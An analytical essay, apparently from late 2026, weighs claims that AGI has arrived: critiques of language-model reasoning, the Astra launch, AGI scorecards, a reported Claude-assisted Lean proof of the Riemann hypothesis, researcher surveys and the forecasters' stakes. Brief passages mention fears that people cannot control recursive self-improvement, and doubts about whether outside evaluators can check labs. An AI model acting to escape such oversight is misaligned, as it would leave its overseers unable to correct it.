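Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that it matters how a behaviour is produced. They cite pigeons that learned in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Few would say that the birds could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study, by a team that included Quattrociocchi, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while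 the models gave firm verdicts.

That finding is useful, but it is a difference in behaviour that a test with more doubtful cases would have exposed. The argument about mechanism is better taken as a warning that if a system gets the right answers in the wrong way, its success on familiar cases doesn't reliably predict its success on unfamiliar ones.

The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure depends on what firms find worth automating as well as on what AI can do. The reply also cites work led by Tyna Eloundou as showing that AI can reliably perform only a small share of the tasks in most jobs, but her team rated which tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time, and did not test whether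 a model could do them. The Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of freelance projects, would have been stronger evidence.

The two sides' one factual disagreement is over how badly the models do when a situation differs a little from the tests, and further testing can settle it. Their disagreement over whether "AGI" should keep its older meaning is about a word, so a critic who wins it shows only that the essay used the wrong name for what the models can do.

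AI had also begun to solve some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing Terence Tao of UCLA, argued that these proofs mostly came from searching quickly through existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. This was a fair reply, but it would not apply to a famous problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

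### Astra and the missing definition

At a press briefing for Astra, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he added that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. A few days later, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, said "AGI has arrived".

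Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions. She argued that what counts as "most economically valuable work" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

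Since neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. Some of these require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

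OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of the computer skills that impressed Brockman. People scored only about 72% on the original OSWorld, but there is no human score for the newer version, so it is unknown whether Astra does worse than people on it.

The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up, and a system should manage at least eight of them. Marcus had pointed to these tasks in his answer to Huang. They include following the plot of a new film, writing accurate biographies, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form a computer can check. OpenAI says Astra did this kind of translation for a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

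However, a different, more capable model had found that solution, and AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what another has done. "AGI has arrived" could mean that a single system has all the required abilities, or only that each ability is found in some system. Brockman's remark was about "this model", so it requires the first meaning.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, provides the most explicit checklist. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and made each worth ten points.

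| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but both scored zero for storing memories because neither learned anything lasting from use. A model that was perfect in every other area would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a model would still have a kind of amnesia and that its high total would be misleading. It would mislead because adding the scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 a zero.

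Retrieval, which measures whether a model recalls facts without inventing them, is worth another ten points, so long-term memory accounts for a fifth of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept long context windows or document searches as substitutes, calling them "contortions" that hide the gap.

Astra's score can't be determined, because testers had not directly evaluated it on some of the abilities in such lists. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would gain points for reasoning about new problems. But a model that can't store what it learns can't meet this definition, however well it does elsewhere. A mathematical discovery of any size wouldn't help either, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, far below the year's most famous result.

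### The Riemann hypothesis and its two authors

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 of them up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million. A function called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to x, and for a million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors with the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

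extended to complex numbers s. His hypothesis is that wherever this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of s is ½. If so, the error in the estimate stays below √x ln x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For a million, that limit is about 550.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general hypothesis about related functions, after about six weeks of work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from his note. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the full-scale situation that resembled it. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me".

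His main example concerns a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even if a zero repeated k times is counted k times. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated 20 times at every point in some set, the set can have no more than 50 points. So one can show that a set is small by building a low-degree polynomial with a heavily repeated zero at every point in the set.

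Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Drawing on ideas from the simplified setting, the pair considered imitating the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude contributed the length of the chain, suggesting √X lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one line alone would astonish other mathematicians.

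In a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. He thought Alpöge had been central to choosing which ideas to explore.

The division of credit is based almost entirely on Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he announced the proof when the company was about to sell shares to the public. But mathematicians have little reason to understate their part in a result like this one. Anthropic had reported earlier that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but found a smaller new result along the way. Either Alpöge's guidance or a better model could explain why the later attempt succeeded. The best way to find out would be to run the same model without him, or with a less expert partner.

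### What the proof checker establishes

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, applies fixed logical rules to make sure there are no gaps. The kernel is ordinary software with no language model in it, so a mistake can't get through just by sounding plausible.

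A kernel could have a bug, though, or a proof could validly prove the wrong statement. James Maynard of Oxford, who thought from the start that the result was very likely correct, warned about the second danger. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both within a day. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, from Lean's shared mathematics library, Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several kernels, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false result.

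Others repeated the work, including Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version, again made with Claude, that was about 76,000 lines long, more than 200 times shorter. It passed checks by six kernels the next day.

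The proof is therefore about as certain as a new theorem can be, but hardly anybody understands it. Alpöge admitted presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

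Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had already worked through an AI proof from October of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

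The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had not decided by 4 December whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told reporters that the rules came from a "pre-AI era" (Forshaw, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026). The institute normally requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

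### From a theorem to superintelligence

Elon Musk concluded that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". In his reply about teenage drivers and household robots, Yann LeCun also stressed that carmakers have billions of hours of driving data (NDTV, 2026). The two men could agree on every fact about the proof and still disagree, because Musk treated superhuman mathematics as enough for superintelligence, while LeCun also wanted competence in the physical world. LeCun's position is stronger, since people normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses humans in nearly everything.

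Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, says that superintelligence is coming soon and that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The proof supports this forecast only if whatever worked in mathematics will also work in AI research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, gave a reason to assume it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. He also has a good answer to the charge of selection. Sceptics could previously suspect that AI had solved only famous problems that happened to suit it, he writes, but they can't easily say so of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named as a warning sign for decades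 beforehand.

His point about testing is less secure. Lean can check every step of a proof exactly and easily. To test a new training idea, a laboratory may have to run a large experiment, and someone has to choose which ideas to test. According to OpenAI's own figures for October, its agents succeeded alone on about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof might foreshadow faster progress in AI, or the ability behind it might not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that models solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

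Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, raised a different objection, that proving a conjecture is not the same as inventing a new framework. Riemann had posed the question, and Alpöge chose the approach. But hard conjectures sometimes force mathematicians to invent frameworks. Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues developed étale cohomology, now a standard tool, largely to prove a set of conjectures by André Weil. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

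Alpöge describes a connection of that sort. Whether it amounts to a new framework and how much of it came from Claude are factual questions, and mathematicians may be able to answer the first once they have understood the proof. Whatever they find, one form of Wilson's objection would remain, because nobody has shown that a model can pick out, unprompted, a question as fruitful as Riemann's.

### Older criticisms after the proof

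The result seriously weakens the idea that language models succeed only by remembering, because no complete proof existed for Claude to have seen in training. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had shown other mathematicians parts of a long draft proof he wrote without AI, but Conrad, who once supervised him, says its approach is completely different from Claude's. Half of the reply that Quattrociocchi and colleagues gave about the Erdős problems also doesn't apply here, because the Riemann hypothesis did not stay open through neglect. They could still argue that Claude recombined known techniques. If so, recombination can achieve far more than their reply implied, and a good deal of admired human mathematics would also count as recombination.

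The language model's proof ran to millions of lines, which shows that small errors don't have to ruin every long argument a model produces. But Lean could reject a wrong step before anything else depended on it, so the proof doesn't show how long an argument a model can get right without a checker.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Even if he is right, Ilya Sutskever's complaint that models transfer skills poorly to other tasks still stands, since someone who trained as narrowly as the student in his example, who practises for 10,000 hours, might well prove a great theorem. The proof is also no evidence that Claude can retain what it learned from the work after the session ends.

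Evidence about transfer has to come from outside mathematics. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects for his newsletter One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most of the mental work people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. He judged the model to be "almost" AGI, or what he calls jagged AGI.

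From a single prompt, Fable turned a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a games console, with no public instructions to follow. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had written it, though he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business. Its research paper on company registration fees had a clever design, and he thought it was close to a real contribution. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. The first Lean proof was also hundreds of times longer than it needed to be, although Claude helped to shorten it within days.

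Mollick chose the projects himself, judged most of them alone and had early access to the model, so his results are closer to an expert's impressions than to an experiment. They match what OpenAI's researchers say about their agents, however. When he asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable first produced an accurate but joyless website with tests, and then a children's game about ringing bells. Each fault took minutes to fix once he pointed it out, but Fable had caught none of them itself. No program exists that could have flagged the course as dull the way Lean automatically rejects a false step in a proof.

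## Researchers' forecasts, past record and interests

Mollick's readers can look at the projects behind his verdict and decide whether they agree. They can check less of a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because it also depends on the forecaster's judgement. That judgement may deserve some weight of its own if people who build AI notice things they can't publish or easily explain. But inside knowledge alone evidently doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about it.

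Evidence on how closeness to the work relates to people's views is mixed. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a survey that found "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology" than public debate suggests. But in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff may know more, or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to take jobs there.

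### What the AAAI respondents doubted

The sceptics' favourite statistic comes from a survey of 475 people that a learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, conducted for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. A fifth of all respondents were students.

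TechSpot and other outlets took this to mean 76% of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If 31% answered the questions on AGI, the 76% comes from about 147 people. The margin of error would then be about seven points either way, which still leaves a large majority. Who responded matters more, since few of them are likely to have worked on the largest models.

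The question asked whether scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI and gave no date, so someone who answered "very unlikely" could still expect AGI by 2030. It also did not define "current approaches". The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were arriving, and some respondents may have had only larger versions of GPT-4 in mind.

Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind conventional planners use. Nobody can measure such a percentage precisely, but the majority's estimate looks too high now that language models rival those planners on many problems without using them as tools.

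A poll from October 2026 shows that many researchers combine doubt about present methods with short forecasts. The website Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These groups make up 66% of respondents, and 52.4% of all respondents said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18.4% must have held both views.

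The poll is too small to show much about researchers in general. Comparing its 52.4% with AAAI's 76% also doesn't measure a change of opinion, because the questions and respondents were different.

### Dates that depend on the question

Two other groups do ask for dates. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016 and published its latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI specialists, economists, superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions) and others.

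| Who answered | When | What has to be possible | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
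| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |

The 56-year gap between the first two rows makes little sense if one takes the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. People may find it much easier to imagine a machine doing any task someone names than to imagine one replacing every surgeon and nursery teacher.

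Sarma's team says that the form of the question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance will reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year.

The published year also depends partly on a calculation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If someone gives 20% for 2045 and 40% for 2075 but never names a year for 50%, that year comes from the fitted curve. And if half the respondents gave 90% for 2042 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, although no respondent gave that probability.

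AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, notes that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. In the 2023 round, most groups of invited researchers responded at similar rates, which makes bias from non-response less of a concern but doesn't correct for people who were never invited.

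The answers, given in December 2024, were also 21 months old when they appeared, and they predate nearly everything that OpenAI and METR have since reported about AI research. The forecast year for a 50% chance of machines that do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest shift, 12 years, came in the year after ChatGPT's release. A date that can move that far in one year is better read as a record of opinion at the time than as a measurement of how far away AGI is.

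The panel's answers are much more recent, but its dates are conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The 50% chance by 2050 applies only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (80% × 50%), and the date for an overall 50% chance would be later.

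Asking experts to predict a panel's views can also mislead readers. In an earlier round, the average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress had most closely matched events. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic objected. The two can differ greatly, because experts who are certain that 23% of a panel will choose a scenario must also think there is no chance that a majority will choose it.

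### Predictions that have come due

Few forecasts of AGI itself have reached their deadlines, so Sarma and colleagues think nobody can yet say how well calibrated the forecasters are. Narrower predictions are easier to check. AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By 4 September it had settled five of the 11 and judged that one had come true. The table sets the four misses beside three well-known statements by LeCun and Marcus.

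| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Within five years, deep learning would "do better than radiologists" | Radiologists were still reading scans in 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year |
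| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | Large gains followed, some of them from new training methods |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI would probably surpass "any single human by the end of 2025" | The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AI agents would be "far from reliable" in 2025, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Mostly right, though programmers came to rely on them |
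| Sam Altman, January 2025 | In 2025, agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Any effect was hard to find outside software |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Not across the industry |

These predictions are famous, and predictions often become famous because they were bold. The settled cases on the list are also skewed towards short deadlines, since a cautious forecast for 2035 can't yet have come true or failed. Even if the five had been a random sample, one success in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Such a list therefore can't establish how reliable either side is overall.

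Several of the verdicts are debatable. The ledger labels Hinton's prediction "Radiologists obsolete", but the words quoted in the table are about ability, not jobs. He also said that people should stop training radiologists, and that his prediction might take ten years to come true instead of five. Those ten years have now passed too. Amodei said in October 2025 that his forecast was already true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. He can defend it that way because he had originally said "the code" without saying whose, but most listeners surely thought he meant code in general. Altman's prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong because he said "may".

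LeCun's claim was the most clearly refuted because he said "never", which a single counterexample can disprove. His example was on the web by the time people tried it on newer models, so it could have been in their training data, but the models also handled variants he hadn't mentioned. He was wrong about what text contains, at least for simple cases, though this doesn't settle his wider argument about the physical world.

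Marcus has a better defence, because he had argued for combining neural networks with symbolic tools. In July 2025 he claimed vindication because leading models had started to run code. He has some grounds for saying that enlarging the networks was not enough. But a reader of his 2022 headline would hardly have expected the next four years of progress, and the obstacle was minor if developers can get round it by giving the model a programming tool.

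The one success in this record was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points out of 42. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. Both worried more than most people about rapid AI progress, yet progress in mathematics was faster than they had expected. The result alone doesn't show that an 8% forecast was wrong.

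Claims of consensus among unnamed researchers have no better record. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) reported from a major conference that December that researchers "all agreed" that scaling no longer delivered meaningful returns. The article names none of them, so no one can be held accountable for the claim, and the models released over the next nine months make it look premature at best.

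Some of the most useful tests of these forecasts are still to come. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage over ten tasks also runs until the end of 2027. LeCun set a later deadline, saying in January 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use present language models as the central part of an AI system.

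### Forecasts revised in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. By AGI he usually means a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He was already giving 2028 as the mean of his forecast at the end of 2011. The revision followed several scientific results in November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though other researchers had not yet checked all of them.

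Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which moves the odds from even to about 1.9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, this implies that he considers the new evidence about 1.9 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. That is a modest update in response to the most famous theorem of the century, but it seems about right if mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI.

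Demis Hassabis' revised forecast, reported in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026), may be a smaller change than it sounds. In January 2025 he was already saying three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, which is within that range. Even if a forecaster's predicted date stays the same, the number of years until that date shrinks as time passes.

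In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy estimated that AGI was a decade away. A few months later, he reported leaving most of his programming to agents, and it is unclear whether he still holds that estimate.

The sharpest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had until then given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's report on Anthropic, that they all now thought this point would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

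Lifland and colleagues start from METR's central estimates, which imply that AI alone has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. That would put the company five months ahead of the scenario. But at the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.24. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion.

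Other forecasters reacted to the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. The article points out that the AI safety community is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Forecasts that several people change after reading the same report are not independent pieces of evidence.

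In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and writes that past predictive failures "are not what is important". A failed forecast doesn't make the event less likely, but it is evidence about the forecaster's judgement, which matters whenever a new forecast rests mainly on that judgement.

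### What each side stands to gain

A speaker's stake in a statement can make the statement less informative without making it false. Suppose a laboratory's chief executive had a 95% chance of calling AGI near if it were near, and an 80% chance if it weren't. Hearing the claim should then multiply a listener's odds that AGI is near by about 1.2 (0.95/0.80). If the executive declined to make the claim, the odds should fall to a quarter of what they were (0.05/0.20).

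The same reasoning applies to critics with rival companies to promote, such as LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton. Chollet and Mike Knoop, who run the ARC Prize, also founded Ndea, a company that pursues AGI partly through automatic program-writing. Chollet's praise for o3 in 2024 is therefore stronger evidence than his complaints about language models. Similarly, OpenAI's admission that people supplied nearly all its main ideas is stronger evidence than its announcement of a research intern.

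Laboratories that are selling shares, or preparing to, gain if investors believe AGI is close. Their staff often own shares as well. Warnings of danger can help them too, because a product that might overpower humanity sounds valuable. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind addressed this suspicion in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that she urged viewers to be wary of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade acknowledges that its 12 published interviews are not a representative sample. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

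Contracts can also give companies a financial interest in denying that AGI is near. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI had a formal definition of AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Microsoft helped write the definition, and under the companies' original agreement it would have lost rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AGI as defined in the contract wouldn't come soon, he was denying something that would have cost his company money.

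Gizmodo also lists industry leaders who now object to the term AGI, including Altman, who called it "not a super useful term", and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who called it "outdated". Gizmodo concludes that language models can't reach AGI and that the industry knows it. That doesn't follow, because executives can stop using a term without changing their forecasts. Dario Amodei says he has always disliked the term, yet the AI he predicted at Davos would meet most definitions of AGI.

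Academics seldom stand to make as much money from their conclusions, but they compete for attention. A paper that reports a striking failure under a memorable title, such as *The Illusion of Thinking*, attracts far more readers than a later one showing that part of the effect was noise. Researchers may also be less likely to write up a test that the models passed. Published failures can therefore make models look weaker than they are, even if every paper is accurate. Two of the best-known critiques came from teams at Apple, which had its own reason to welcome doubts because it lagged behind its rivals in language models.

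The two sides differ most in what outsiders can check. Readers who distrust a critic's motives can usually repeat the test, as people did with Apple's puzzles, but to check a laboratory's account of its own research they have to rely on whoever the company lets in. Critics quoted by Mother Jones question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but at its own discretion. That leaves METR in a much weaker position than a bank examiner, who doesn't need the bank's permission.
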